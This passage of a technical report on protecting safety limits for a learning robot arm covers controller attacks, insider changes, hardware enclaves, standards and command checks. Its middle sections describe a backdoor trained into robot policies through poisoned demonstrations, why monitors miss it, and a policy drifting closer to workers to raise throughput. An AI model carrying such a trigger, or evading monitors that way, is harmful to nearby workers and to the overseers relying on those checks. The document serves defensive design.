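For several years the company mainly advised customers to secure the robot's surroundings. In a 2018 advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the company recommended giving only trusted people access to the control box and pendant, and keeping the robot off the network unless the application needed a connection. By April 2022, according to the company's statement in NIST's *CVE-2018-10635 Detail*, software version 5.10 had added a configurable firewall and better support for encrypted connections. The two older generations of arms, CB2 and CB3, still depended on a trusted factory network.

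Universal Robots' current software ships with network services switched off, uses separate passwords for administration, operating mode and safety, and logs security-relevant changes. According to Universal Robots' *C203 PolyScope detected a mismatch*, the controller also compares the safety parameters shown on the screen with the ones the arm is using. This check can detect a difference between the two, but not a wrong value that appears in both.

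Attackers can still get into a robot's controller through the network. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that let anyone who could reach one network service run commands on the controller without logging in. The flaw could be exploited only if the service was switched on, CISA knew of no attacks that used it, and version 5.25.1 fixed it. *CVE-2020-10265* (2020), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, had already listed the same service as having no authentication.

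The company now says such intrusions should not endanger workers. Martin Olesen, its head of software product management, told Dodds (2026), in *Cobots vs. Hackers*, that independent safety functions keep protective stops and speed and force limits in place even if the main controller is compromised. That is a good defense against an attack on the path to the motors, but it works against the 2017 attack only if a compromised main controller cannot also give those functions new settings. Olesen did not describe how the functions receive their settings.

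### Five classes of attack

Also in 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, took over an ABB IRC5 controller that was driving an IRB140, a caged arm with six axes and a 6 kg payload. They reasoned that a robot should read its sensors accurately, carry out its program, move precisely and not harm people, and they identified five classes of attack on those requirements:

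- Control loop alteration changes the settings that govern how the motors follow their targets. These include speed limits, the characteristics of the brakes, and the weight and shape of the arm and workpiece.
- Calibration tampering makes the controller misjudge where the joints are.
- Production logic tampering alters the task program.
- User-perceived state alteration makes the pendant show something false.
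- Robot state alteration changes the real operating mode without the operator's knowledge.

Attacks in the first class can change the stored limit directly. Calibration tampering leaves the limit unchanged but makes the safety check compare it with false measurements. In a learning robot, the equivalent of production logic tampering is an attack on the policy or its training data.

The two classes that concern the robot's state fit less well into a scheme with three targets: number, program and path. Quarta and colleagues altered the pendant to show manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. An attacker could do this without changing any limit, and workers would reach into the arm's workspace if they believed the screen. A threat list for a shared bench therefore needs a fourth target, people's beliefs about what the arm is doing.

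In the tests, halving one control setting moved the tool less than 2 mm off its path, enough to spoil some workpieces but little danger to a hand. The team prepared altered files for the destructive calibration attack but did not run it. They showed the files to a laboratory technician, who confirmed that the attack would damage the arm. The team had no cobot to test, so they inferred from the software of ABB's YuMi cobot that its operating mode could be switched in the same way. ABB (2016) issued updates for four reported flaws before the paper appeared.

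For designers of a protected check, where the existing checks are located matters more than the individual flaws. The speed and position supervision that the team examined depended on the main computer, so anyone who controlled that computer could edit the comparison. Users could not reprogram the separate safety board, which was built mostly from relays and fixed circuits, and none of the team's attacks altered it.

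### People with the password

Quarta and colleagues sent a survey to 50 robotics experts and received 20 replies. About 30% of respondents found the default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had customised them.

The second figure, 60%, comes from 11 of 18 answers. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 80%. It was not random, because the researchers chose whom to approach, and 11 respondents had their experience in academia against six in industry. "Customised" is also ambiguous. The paper's appendix gives sensors that track people as an example, so some of those who reported customising may have made their robots safer, and the 60% does not measure the share of users who weaken safety limits.

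Other answers give better reasons for putting legitimate users on the list. Half of the 18 who answered said that employees were not accountable for changes to the robot's program, and five of 18 enforced no access control on the robot. In such a workplace, a manager who wants more handovers per hour could change a limit without exploiting any software flaws. An enclave that accepts any change made with the right password can't stop someone who has the password from removing a limit they find inconvenient or changing one by mistake. The defences are mostly organisational: a second person who must approve the change, a log that the first person cannot edit, and limits that slow the work no more than safety requires.

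### A behaviour planted in the policy

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a policy and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (September 2026) reported planting one in policies for two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. The two tasks were sorting screws by colour and packing parts. They altered five training demonstrations, a tenth of the total, so that the arm would drop an item while lifting it if an ordinary workplace object was in the camera's view.

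Each arm performed each task ten times with the trigger and ten times without it. With the trigger, the planted behaviour occurred in 36 of 40 runs. Without it, the policies completed the normal task in 37 of 40. Every combination of arm and task scored at least eight out of ten on both measures. The results include no untampered policy, so the backdoor may have reduced performance slightly. Still, someone testing these robots without the trigger would have seen policies that worked well.

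Zhang and colleagues explain why two common kinds of monitor could miss the planted movement. One kind enforces physical limits, and the movement stays within the permitted joint positions, torques and forces. The other learns a pattern of normal operation and flags departures from it, but a common object at the edge of a workbench is only a small departure. The second explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not run such a monitor to test it. Zhang and colleagues did test two defences on the sorting task. After further training on clean demonstrations, the planted behaviour still worked in three or four runs out of five. Removing suspicious regions from the camera image before it reached the policy reduced that to one in five, but this method assumes that the trigger is not on the objects the robot is handling.

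The result for further training suggests that if the supplier's policy arrived with a backdoor, the bench's overnight run might not remove it, even after another month of ordinary handovers. The bench's own recordings are also training data, so anyone who can write to the folder where they are stored belongs on the threat list.

A working check would still keep a backdoored policy within the speed limit, which rules out the worst collisions, but it would not stop the policy from dropping a part. A 3 kg bracket that falls 0.9 metres lands at 4.2 metres per second with about 26 joules of energy, and no limit on the arm's speed, distance or contact force applies to it. The gripper needs its own rule, such as staying closed until a separate sensor confirms that the worker is holding the part.

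### Changes nobody intended

A policy can also drift. Suppose each night's training moves the handover point 5 mm closer to the worker, because a shorter wait for the worker's hand raises the number of handovers per hour. Each day's version looks normal compared with the previous day's, but after 40 nights the arm reaches 20 cm further than it did when the integrator assessed the bench. A monitor that compares each day with the day before will miss gradual change, whether training or an attacker causes it. The remedy is to compare every new version with the approved one.

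A software update can accidentally create a way around a safety limit. Universal Robots' *Safety Notice* (2026) warned of a fault in versions 5.17.0 to 5.25.0 of the company's robot software. Some network services kept running although the screen showed them as disabled, and some accepted remote motion commands while a person was controlling the arm from the pendant. Robots were exposed only if a user had opened the network ports, and the company knew of no cases in the field. But a factory that updated from an older version to 5.17.0 could have introduced both problems without knowing it.

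Refusing updates is also unsafe. Version 5.25.1 fixed both this fault and the flaw rated 9.8. Quarta and colleagues observed that factories put off updates because they fear downtime and new bugs, which leaves known flaws open for longer. A better rule is to install the update and repeat the safety tests before anyone goes back to the bench.

The most ordinary way to bypass a limit is to change a tool without updating its settings. Suppose the check calculates the speed of the gripper's tip from the speed of one joint, and the stored settings place the tip half a metre from that joint. At 0.5 radians per second, the calculated speed is 250 mm/s. If a technician fits a gripper that is 20 cm longer and leaves the settings alone, the tip actually moves at 350 mm/s. In the simple collision model, contact force is proportional to speed, so it rises by 40% too. The tip can also reach 20 cm into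 a forbidden region while the calculation still places it outside. The arm moves too fast because the check uses the wrong tool length, even though the stored limit, the program and the path are all intact.

### A threat table for the handover bench

Protected hardware is the main defence in only the first four rows of the table below. In the other rows, the defence depends mainly on independent measurements, control over training data and updates, or how the factory manages its staff.

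| Who or what acts | Interface | Target | Possible result at the bench | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider on the factory network | Controller's network service | Stored number | The top speed rises tenfold and the checksum still matches | Protected storage that accepts only signed changes |
| Malicious program inside the cell | Messages that carry motion commands | Path to the motors | Commands reach the motors without a check | Motor interface that takes commands only from the check |
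| Former contractor | USB port or old remote-access account | Checking program | A replacement program accepts every command | Verification of the program at start-up; closed ports and accounts |
| Intruder alone with the open cabinet | Chip and wiring | Number and program | The check misreads or skips a limit | Locked cabinet; hardware that resists physical and fault attacks |
| Production manager | Pendant and valid password | Stored number | The arm works faster than the assessment allows | Second approver; log that the manager cannot edit |
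| Technician | Tool changer | Tool data behind the check | The tip moves faster than the calculated speed | Automatic tool identification; slowest limits for an unknown tool |
| Retrained policy | Payload report | Choice of limit | A heavy casting travels at the empty gripper's speed | Payload measurement that does not rely on the policy |
| Retrained policy | Overnight training run | Assumptions behind the number | The arm takes a new route and traps a hand | Forbidden region enforced outside the policy; comparison with the approved version |
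| Supplier of demonstrations or a trained policy | Training data | Policy | The arm drops a bracket when a trigger appears | Control over data sources; separate rule for opening the gripper |
| Software manufacturer, by mistake | Update | Path and display | The arm obeys a remote command during manual work | Repeat of the safety tests before people return |
| Intruder | Pendant screen | Worker's belief about the arm | The worker reaches in while the motors are on | Hard-wired status lamp and mode switch |
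| Dirt, glare or an attacker's light | Scanner | Measurements used by the check | The worker appears further away than they are | Second sensor of another type; stop when the two disagree |

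## Choosing the hardware that holds the limits

Protected hardware is the main defence against four of the threats on the bench's list: an outsider on the network, a malicious program inside the cell, a contractor who replaces the check, and an intruder at the open cabinet. The five kinds an engineer can choose from differ in which of these attackers they stop and in what happens when a component fails on its own.

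- A separate safety controller works outside the main computer, normally with two processors, either of which can stop the arm.
- A safety-rated core is a part of the main chip that the chipmaker has designed for safety functions, with built-in tests for faults. Other cores on the chip run ordinary software.
- An enclave such as Arm's TrustZone runs the check on the same cores as the ordinary software, in turns.
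- A hypervisor is software that divides one computer into isolated machines, called partitions. One partition can run the check on a core of its own.
- A secure element, or a trusted platform module (TPM), is a small chip that guards keys and settings.

Designers often combine the first two. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes three layouts, each with two channels, or independent routes from a measurement to a stop. Both channels can run on external processors, or one can run on a processor the robot already has. In the most compact layout, one channel runs on the central computing processor and the other on the communication processor, so the robot needs no extra chip for safety.

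A secure element or TPM can't enforce the limits alone. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, describe a TPM as only one component of a complete enclave, because an enclave also has to run critical code in isolation. At the bench, a TPM could help detect at start-up that someone had altered the limits file. It could not compare the arm's speed with 250 mm/s a thousand times a second, and once ordinary software has loaded the limit into ordinary memory, the TPM no longer protects it.

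### How TrustZone runs a check

When the robot powers up, the processor starts in the secure world. In a process called secure boot, code built into the chip verifies the digital signature of the next program before running it, that program verifies the one after it, and so on. If the contractor has swapped the check for a version that accepts every command, the signature doesn't match and the robot doesn't start. But secure boot examines programs only as they load. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) point out in *CyFence* that it does nothing against an attacker who exploits a memory bug in a program that is already running.

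The start-up code then divides the memory and the devices between the two worlds. On processors large enough to run Linux, one hardware controller controls access to the memory and another controls access to the devices, as *MATEE* (2026) describes. Microcontrollers use two "attribution units" instead, according to *Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025). Every memory request from a core carries a bit that marks which world it comes from. The two worlds also have separate sets of addresses. In Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), address 0x8000 refers to a different location in each world. Normal software has no way to refer to the secure location, while secure software can reach both.

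For the bench, the secure world would hold the motor interface and a timer along with the limits and the check. The camera driver and the network connection would stay outside with the policy. Not every chip may allow this split, because Arm's *SoC and CPU System-Wide Approach to Security* describes TrustZone as a range of components from which chip designers choose. An engineer therefore has to confirm that the motor interface on the actual chip can be assigned to the secure world.

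The timer matters because isolation alone doesn't make the check run. If the robot's ordinary software has to call the check before each command, an intruder who controls that software can stop the calls. *GAROTA* (2021) describes this problem on microcontrollers, where malware can skip a periodic safety task even though the hardware protects the task's code. It uses a protected timer to force the task to run. *Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) applies the same idea with TrustZone on a small drone. Only secure code can configure the timer, and Linux can't block its interrupt.

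When the timer fires, the core jumps to its most privileged level, where a small program called the secure monitor takes over. The two worlds share most of the core's registers, so the monitor saves the values Linux was using, flips the bit that marks the current world, loads the secure world's values and starts the check. The check reads the proposed command, compares it with the limits and writes an acceptable value to the motor interface. The monitor then reverses the switch, and Linux continues where it stopped. Normal software can also request the switch with a special instruction. Trusted Firmware-A's *Firmware Design* documents an open-source monitor that handles both requests and interrupts, so a robot maker doesn't have to write one from scratch. On microcontrollers, which have no monitor, normal code enters the secure world through listed entry points, and the hardware raises an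 error if it tries to enter anywhere else.

Longari and Pozone's team measured how long this takes on a low-to-mid-range microcontroller board. The two switches took 8 and 4 microseconds. The check itself took 15 microseconds when it looked up values in a prepared table and 490 when it called a mathematics library, for totals of 27 and 502. The application was a simulated car brake with a 5-millisecond cycle, and the team considered both totals negligible. On a robot arm whose motor loop runs 1,000 times a second, 27 microseconds is less than 3% of a cycle, but 502 is about half. Either would fit if the check ran at the policy's rate of 50 commands a second. *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted* proposes checking only some commands when there isn't time to check them all, but that is a poor fit for a limit that has to hold on every command.

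Sharing a core can also delay the normal world. On microcontrollers, a setting described in Arm's *CMSIS-Core (Cortex-M)* lets secure interrupts take priority over normal ones. Some secure jobs even block all normal interrupts until they finish. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) explains that this can delay the regular tick the normal world's operating system uses to keep time. If that system also runs the motor loop, a long secure job could disturb the arm's movement. A sensible designer would therefore verify signatures on new limits only while the arm is at rest.

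None of this is common practice yet. Habeeb and Chen had difficulty finding real-world examples of TrustZone guaranteeing a timely response, although researchers have been producing designs for years. Deployed systems mostly use TrustZone for secure boot and cryptography, and Arm's list of typical uses includes authentication, payment and key storage.

### How a hypervisor partition runs a check

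A partition gives the check its own core, so no core has to switch to the check and back. Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Jiao*, built such a system for industrial arms on a chip with four main cores. They used Jailhouse, a hypervisor that starts after Linux has booted and takes control beneath it. Jailhouse gives each partition fixed cores, memory and devices. Each partition's memory addresses pass through a second translation table that only the hypervisor can edit, so the partition can't access any memory missing from that table.

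*Jiao* has three partitions. One runs Linux and the users' applications, another runs real-time motor control, and the third, the safety partition, owns the electrical lines to the motor-enable circuit, the brake relays and the emergency stop. The safety partition monitors a regular signal from the motor control and checks commands against preset ranges. If either check fails, it switches off the motor-enable line or applies the brakes, and the arm stops regardless of the commands on the network. A person has to acknowledge the stop before the arm can move again.

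New settings travel from Linux to the motor control through a shared area of memory. The sender adds a checksum, a sequence number and a time stamp, and then triggers an interrupt. If the receiving partition rejects the update, it keeps its last good settings. These checks catch corrupted, repeated and late messages but, like the checksum on the UR3, would not catch a deliberate change by someone who controls Linux. Protection against an intruder therefore depends on the preset ranges in the safety partition. Yen and colleagues count force limits among the settings that matter most for safety and that users change most often, so updates to them would be routine.

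Yen and colleagues measured timing. Over ten minutes of a control loop running 1,000 cycles per second, 2.04% of cycles deviated by more than 50 microseconds when other software shared the cores, and none did after partitioning. The largest deviation fell from 321.5 to 32.8 microseconds. That is a large improvement for smooth motor control, but it does little to protect the worker's hand, because an arm at 1 m/s travels only about 0.3 mm in 321.5 microseconds and the loop missed no cycles even without partitioning. They left systematic fault injection for later work, so their results don't show how reliably the safety partition would stop an arm.

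Partitions still share parts of the chip. *SP-IMPact* (2025) describes contention for the cache, the main memory and the system bus as a significant remaining problem. A policy that processes camera images could slow down a check on another core by keeping the memory busy. Designers can reserve part of the cache and cap each partition's use of memory, but *SP-IMPact* calls the tuning complex and time-consuming.

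Hypervisors also differ in how fixed their partitions are. According to *A code-level survey of CPU scheduling mechanisms in open-source embedded hypervisors* (2026), Bao's layout can't change while the machine runs, whereas an administrator can add, remove or move Xen's virtual machines without a restart. That flexibility is useful in a data centre but unwelcome around a safety limit. With Jailhouse, Linux controls the whole chip until the hypervisor starts, so secure boot has to cover Linux, the hypervisor and the partition layout. Otherwise, an intruder could alter the layout before it takes effect.

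### Why isolation is not fault tolerance

Isolation prevents other software from interfering with the check. Fault tolerance means the check still works, or the arm still stops, after a component has failed. The older robot standard required fault tolerance. In Texas Instruments' summary, a single fault in any safety-related part must not cause the loss of the safety function.

Suppose a TrustZone enclave stores the limit of 250 mm/s, and one memory cell fails. Changing a single bit can turn 250 into 2,298. No software has crossed the boundary between the secure and normal worlds, so TrustZone raises no alarm, and the check keeps enforcing the wrong limit. Memory with error correction would repair this fault, but a faulty clock is harder to detect from inside the chip. If the clock runs at twice its proper rate, the check counts 10 milliseconds when only 5 have passed. An arm moving at 500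 mm/s covers 2.5 mm in those 5 milliseconds, so the check calculates a speed of 250 mm/s and accepts the motion.

A second processor with its own clock would calculate 500 and stop the arm. The enclave lacks this check, and it shares its clock, power supply and silicon with the policy it guards, so one voltage dip can disrupt both. A hypervisor partition has the same weakness, even if it has its own core. A safety-rated core is better protected because the chipmaker adds fault tests, often by running the same instructions on two copies of the core and comparing the results. It may still depend on a power supply that serves the whole chip.

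Ordinary computing hardware can disqualify software that behaves correctly. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a standard industrial control program running in a container on the robot's Linux computer received a stop message and commanded the halt. The program did not count as a certified endpoint because the computer had no safety rating.

### What the 2025 standard asks for

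By default, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 accepted control systems that met performance level d with a Category 3 structure, which in practice means two channels arranged so that a single fault doesn't disable the safety function. It also accepted the roughly equivalent grade from a different family of standards, safety integrity level (SIL) 2, with a hardware fault tolerance of 1.

The 2025 edition adds a third option. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that a safety function may now qualify at level d or SIL 2 if its probability of dangerous failure is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, roughly one dangerous failure in 260 years of continuous running. This allows a Category 2 structure, which has one channel and regular automatic tests. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with staff of a controller maker, had already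 raised the question of whether single-channel safety would come to robotics.

A member of the standards committee explains the reasoning in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an article supplied by the chipmaker Analog Devices. He argues that in complex electronics, design mistakes are a greater worry than random breakdowns. He adds that modern chips can be more reliable than older mechanical parts and that they test themselves more often. The first argument is sound, since two identical processors will have the same design mistakes, but it supports using two different designs at least as well as using one channel. Analog Devices also stands to gain from rules that allow the use of a single, more capable chip.

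The standard no longer rules out a single-channel design because of its structure, but the new option is demanding. According to ELE Times, a single channel reaches the required figure if its mean time to a dangerous failure is 62 years and its tests detect 90% of dangerous failures. TrustZone contributes nothing to that 90%, so a designer who wanted to rely on a single enclave would have to add tests of the memory, the clock and the processor, and then show that they work.

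Part 2 of the standard sets default levels for complete installations. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists level d for protective stops and reduced-speed monitoring, and level c for emergency stops. A designer may use different levels after a more thorough risk assessment. The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

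ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) now covers security as well as safety, with separate clauses on fault detection, the parameters of safety functions and cybersecurity. According to Universal Robots, the cybersecurity clause requires a threat assessment, and if an attack could create a safety risk, the manufacturer must provide ways to prevent unauthorised access to hardware, software and configuration data. A robot therefore needs both a low failure rate, which a duplicated safety controller traditionally provides, and protected settings, which an enclave can help to secure.

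### How attackers get past an enclave

Some attacks on enclaves require physical access to the chip, but exploiting bugs in the enclave's own software requires only a program running on the robot. Secure programs can read and write the normal world's memory, but they have no record of which normal program owns which part of it. An untrusted program can therefore pass the enclave an address that the program itself is not allowed to access, and the enclave will read or write there on the program's behalf. *MATEE* proposes a defence against these attacks that uses pointer authentication, an Arm feature that attaches a short cryptographic code to an address.

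Shared memory can also let an attacker bypass the check. Suppose the policy's software writes a command for 200 mm/s to shared memory and the check approves it. A malicious program could change the command to 2,000 mm/s before the check copies it to the motors, which would then receive a speed the check never approved. Habeeb and Chen assume that shared memory can change at any moment, so their library copies replies into private memory before a program uses them.

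The more code an enclave contains, the more such mistakes it is likely to have. Abela and colleagues warn that moving too much software inside turns the enclave into another ordinary environment. Longari and Pozone's team left the controller outside for the same reason, which they noted is particularly strong for machine-learning controllers. The learned policy is large and changes often, so it should stay in the normal world.

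Shared hardware can also leak information. On-chip enclaves use the same caches and other internal parts as untrusted software, which makes switching fast but lets an attacker infer secrets from effects such as timing. According to Abela and colleagues, researchers had demonstrated practical attacks on all the main commercial designs by 2023. A separate security chip avoids the shared parts, but communication with it is slower. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers mostly use leaks to recover keys, although leaks can also reveal the parameters of machine-learning models. Some of these attacks measure power use or radio emissions and need equipment near the chip, while timing attacks can work through software alone.

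Leakage matters less for a safety limit than for a bank's PINs, because a speed limit such as 250 mm/s isn't secret. The danger is that an intruder could steal a key that authorises new limits. Digital signatures largely avoid this, because the robot needs only the public key to verify a signature, and the private key that creates signatures can be kept off the robot.

Voltage and clock faults are a more direct threat to the check. Many chips let software adjust both to save power, and a processor that runs too fast or on too little voltage makes mistakes. *Obelix* (2025) discusses Plundervolt, an earlier attack in which lowering the voltage corrupted multiplications but not additions inside an enclave. A check that multiplies a joint's speed by the length of the arm would depend on that kind of instruction. *Obelix* also describes Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in physical memory and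 so bypasses the processor's access rules.

*CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) studied a different hardware protection, which attaches bounds and permissions to each memory pointer. In emulation, most of the attacks succeeded with only one or two faults. But faults caused from software are often less precise than those caused by lasers or electromagnetic pulses, so an attacker without physical access would find it much harder to place the right one. Habeeb and Chen address software-induced faults by requiring hardware that manages power, voltage and clock speed independently of the untrusted operating system. An engineer choosing a chip for the bench should ask for the same.

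An attacker with physical access to the chip can inject faults more precisely and cheaply. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* puts the cost of equipment at tens of dollars for voltage faults and a few hundred for electromagnetic pulses. One fault is enough if it hits a decision that other protections depend on, such as secure boot or the lock on the debugging port. If that port is left open, the attacker doesn't need a fault, because standard tools can read the memory and control the program. Habeeb and Chen exclude physical attacks from their guarantees.

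This weakness matters less for a robot than for a payment terminal. Someone alone with the open cabinet could find it easier to rewire the stop circuit or the motor drives than to attack the chip. Against physical tampering, a locked cabinet and a closed debugging port are probably better value than a chip that resists laser attacks.

### What makers offer now

Most current cobots already have a duplicated safety system, according to their makers. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, last updated in May 2026, states that every robot the company makes has two hardware channels and reaches level d with Category 3. The testing firm TÜV Rheinland has certified the current models to the 2011 edition, and Universal Robots plans certification to the 2025 edition by January 2027. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety performance* gives the same level and category for its collaborative robot, along with SIL 2 and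 a hardware fault tolerance of 1. Neither company cites the new single-channel option as a reason to drop its second channel.

Universal Robots also states that users cannot disable the "fundamental collaborative safety" of its arms, although they can configure, deactivate or mute certain functions. Its security certification is less advanced. The company says its development process was certified in December 2025, and it plans to obtain a product certificate at security level 1 for its newer software by 2027. Level 1 is the lowest of four in the IEC 62443 standards and is meant to protect against casual or accidental violations. The higher levels are meant for determined intruders like those of 2017.

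The chipmaker NXP offers safety processors to work alongside NVIDIA's IGX Thor, a computer for AI-driven machines. It describes a "checker-doer" pattern, in which one component acts and another monitors it. NXP also offers secure elements and the EdgeLock Secure Enclave to protect against cyberattacks. It thus uses different hardware to handle faults and attacks, and it does not mention keeping a robot's speed limits in the enclave.

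### Safety controller, enclave or both

The costs in this table are relative, and "none alone" means that a designer would have to add fault tests or a second channel.

| Place for the limits | Keeps out | Fault coverage | Timing | Added cost | Certification record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate duplicated safety controller | Main computer's software, if it cannot rewrite the settings | A single fault in either channel | Own processors and clocks | High: extra processors and wiring | Long record in robots at level d |
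| Safety-rated core on the main chip | Software on other cores, if the chip blocks their access | Built-in tests; a second channel for full duplication | Own core; may share memory | Medium: a more specialised chip | Chipmakers document it as a route to certification |
| TrustZone enclave | Normal-world software, including the operating system | None alone | Needs a secure timer; shares a core | Low for parts, higher for development | Mostly keys and secure boot; motion checks remain in research |
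| Hypervisor partition | Software in other partitions | None alone | Own core; shared cache and memory can cause delays | Low for parts, higher for tuning | Established in cars and aircraft; prototypes in robots |
| Secure element or TPM | People and programs without the right key | Cannot run the check | No part in the motion loop | Low: one small chip | Security uses, not robot safety functions |

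There is a good case for using only an ordinary safety controller. Universal Robots' configurable safety functions cover tool, elbow and joint speed, contact force, momentum, stopping time, stopping distance and up to eight boundary planes. These are most of the limits an integrator calculates for a bench like this one. The controller applies them to the arm's motion whatever the policy has learned, and none of the attacks by Quarta and colleagues altered the separate safety board in their robot. An enclave would add code, certification work and another route for loading settings. If the limits rarely change, and only a trusted person at the robot can change them, the added complexity may well outweigh the safety benefit.

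An enclave can protect against altered limits like those in the 2017 attack, which a second channel cannot. It verifies that an authorised person has signed a new limit before the main computer passes it on. This works only if there is no other way to make unsigned changes, and a flaw in the enclave could still deliver bad limits to both channels. It is more secure to have the safety controller verify the signature itself and to keep the private key off the robot.

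An enclave can also reduce nuisance stops. A policy that has learned to work close to the limit may trip the safety controller many times a day. A check in an enclave or a partition could lower the commanded speed before the controller trips, so that the arm stays under the limit and keeps working.

Many of Universal Robots' safety functions have two sets of limits, normal and reduced, but the bench may need a row for every combination of tool and payload. An integrator might be tempted to put the full table in the enclave and set the safety controller to the highest speed in it. Then only the enclave would stop the arm from carrying a heavy casting at the speed allowed for an empty gripper. The enclave would be performing a safety function and would need the fault coverage that level d requires. Without that coverage, the enclave may make the safety controller's limits stricter, but nobody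 should depend on it to make a looser limit safe.

An engineer can settle most cases with four questions, in this order:

1. Could someone be hurt if the limit failed? If so, a safety controller or safety-rated core has to enforce it at the required performance level, which is d for most arms and b for the small, slow Class I robots unless the application demands more.
2. Can software on the main computer change that controller's settings? If so, the controller should verify signed changes itself. If it can't, an enclave should do so and block every other route.
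3. Does the policy often run into the limit? If so, a check in an enclave or a partition can slow commands first. An enclave suits a short check on a chip with no core to spare, and a partition suits a longer one that needs to run all the time.
4. Can strangers open the cabinet? If so, a lock and a closed debugging port come before any more elaborate protection of the chip.

Given these answers, the handover bench should have a duplicated safety controller with worst-case limits for the parts it handles, signed changes to those limits, and a locked cabinet. The enclave becomes worthwhile once overnight training produces a policy that keeps tripping the stop.

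## Programming the check between learned commands and the motors

Someone has to program the check no matter which processor holds the limits. The check protects the worker at the bench only if every command must pass through it before reaching a motor.

### One route to the motors

The surest way to enforce this rule is to give the learning software no connection to the motors. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built two machines this way, a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. In both, a hypervisor separates an untrusted partition, which runs a neural network, from a protected one, which runs the check and has sole control of the motor interface. The network can write any value into the channel between them, but the motors move only when the protected partition sends them a command.

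A second bus can carry motor commands that bypass the check. Suppose an integrator later mounts the bench's arm on a motorised rail and wires the rail to the main computer because the safety cabinet has no free connector. The check limits the gripper to 250 mm/s relative to the arm's base, but the policy or an intruder can drive the base along the rail at 1 m/s. The gripper can then approach the worker at 1.25 m/s, even though every command that reached the check was acceptable. A service connector on a motor drive also allows commands to bypass the check if the drive accepts targets from a laptop.

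Someone who plugs into the processor's debug port can pause the program just after the comparison and change the approved command before it reaches the motors. Pausing the program is also dangerous if the drives keep following the last speed they received. The integrator should therefore close the port and set the drives to stop when approved commands stop arriving. The integrator can find many ways around the check by switching it off and sending commands from everywhere else in the cell. If anything moves, a command has reached the motors by another route.

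### Clipping each command

The simplest check replaces any value above the limit with the limit itself. When a command has several parts, doing this to each part separately can change the direction of motion. Suppose the policy outputs a command to move the gripper at 0.8 m/s along the bench and 0.3 m/s towards the worker, and the limit is 0.5 m/s in each direction. Limiting the parts separately gives 0.5 and 0.3 m/s, which slows the gripper but also turns its path about 10 degrees towards the worker. Multiplying both parts by 0.625 instead gives 0.5 and 0.19 m/s and keeps the direction.

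*VBOC* (2023) gives another reason to scale joint speeds together. It proves that if an arm can stay within its position, speed and torque limits from its present posture and speeds, it can also do so from the same posture with every joint speed reduced by the same factor. The proof assumes the motors are strong enough to hold the arm against gravity in any posture, and it does not cover reducing joint speeds by different factors.

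### Stopping before a virtual wall

Clipping to a fixed top speed fails near a boundary. A virtual wall is a surface in the protected settings that the arm must not cross, for example a plane in front of the steel fixture where it could trap a hand. Suppose the check runs every 4 milliseconds and the arm can brake at 3.33 m/s², as in the earlier separation example. A command passes only if

v·dt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

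where v is the proposed speed towards the wall, dt the cycle time, a the braking deceleration and d the remaining distance. The first term is how far the arm travels before the check can act again, and the second is its braking distance.

With 0.12 m left, the highest speed that passes the check is about 0.88 m/s. At that speed, the arm would travel 3.5 mm during the cycle and 116 mm while braking, a total just under 0.12 m.

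If the check only compares the speed with a stored maximum of 1.0 m/s, a command for 1.0 m/s passes. The arm then travels 4 mm during the cycle and another 150 mm while braking, so it stops 34 mm beyond the wall. It crosses the wall at about 0.48 m/s, more than three times the 0.13 m/s limit given by the contact formula for a trapped hand. A check of position alone would also miss the problem, because the arm is still on the permitted side when the command arrives. Lowering the fixed speed limit would not solve the problem, because the safe speed falls as the arm nears the wall, from 0.56 m/s at 5 cm to 0.25 m/s at 1 cm and zero at the wall.

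The brakes can also always slow the robot as quickly as the rule requires. After one 4-millisecond cycle at 0.88 m/s, the permitted speed has fallen by about 0.013 m/s, which is as much as the brakes can remove in that time. *Viability-Preserving Passive Torque Control* (2025) applies the same idea to an arm's joints. It limits each joint's acceleration so that, after the next step, maximum braking can still stop the joint before the end of its range.

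Running the check less often lowers the permitted speed only slightly. At the policy's own rate of 50 commands a second, the permitted speed at 0.12 m is still 0.83 m/s. Response delay and weaker braking lower it more. If measurement and braking together take 100 milliseconds to respond, that delay replaces the cycle time in the formula and the speed drops to 0.62 m/s. If a heavy casting reduces the deceleration by a quarter, the speed is 0.76 m/s.

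Treating the deceleration as constant is a simplification. *VRA* (2026) explains that the deceleration an electric joint can achieve varies with its speed because the motor's voltage is limited. Near top speed, a calculation that assumes constant braking may overestimate what the motor can deliver. The stored deceleration should therefore be the lowest value across the whole range of speeds for a worn, fully loaded arm.

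The inequality suits a small protected program because accepting or rejecting a command takes a few multiplications and additions. Only finding the highest permitted speed takes a square root, which a precomputed table can replace.

### Switching to a fallback controller

When a command fails the test, the check can switch control to a simpler program instead of correcting the command, an approach called the Simplex design. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as pairing a high-performance but unverified controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor selects which controller drives the motors. According to Nesti and colleagues, engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, well before those controllers were neural networks.

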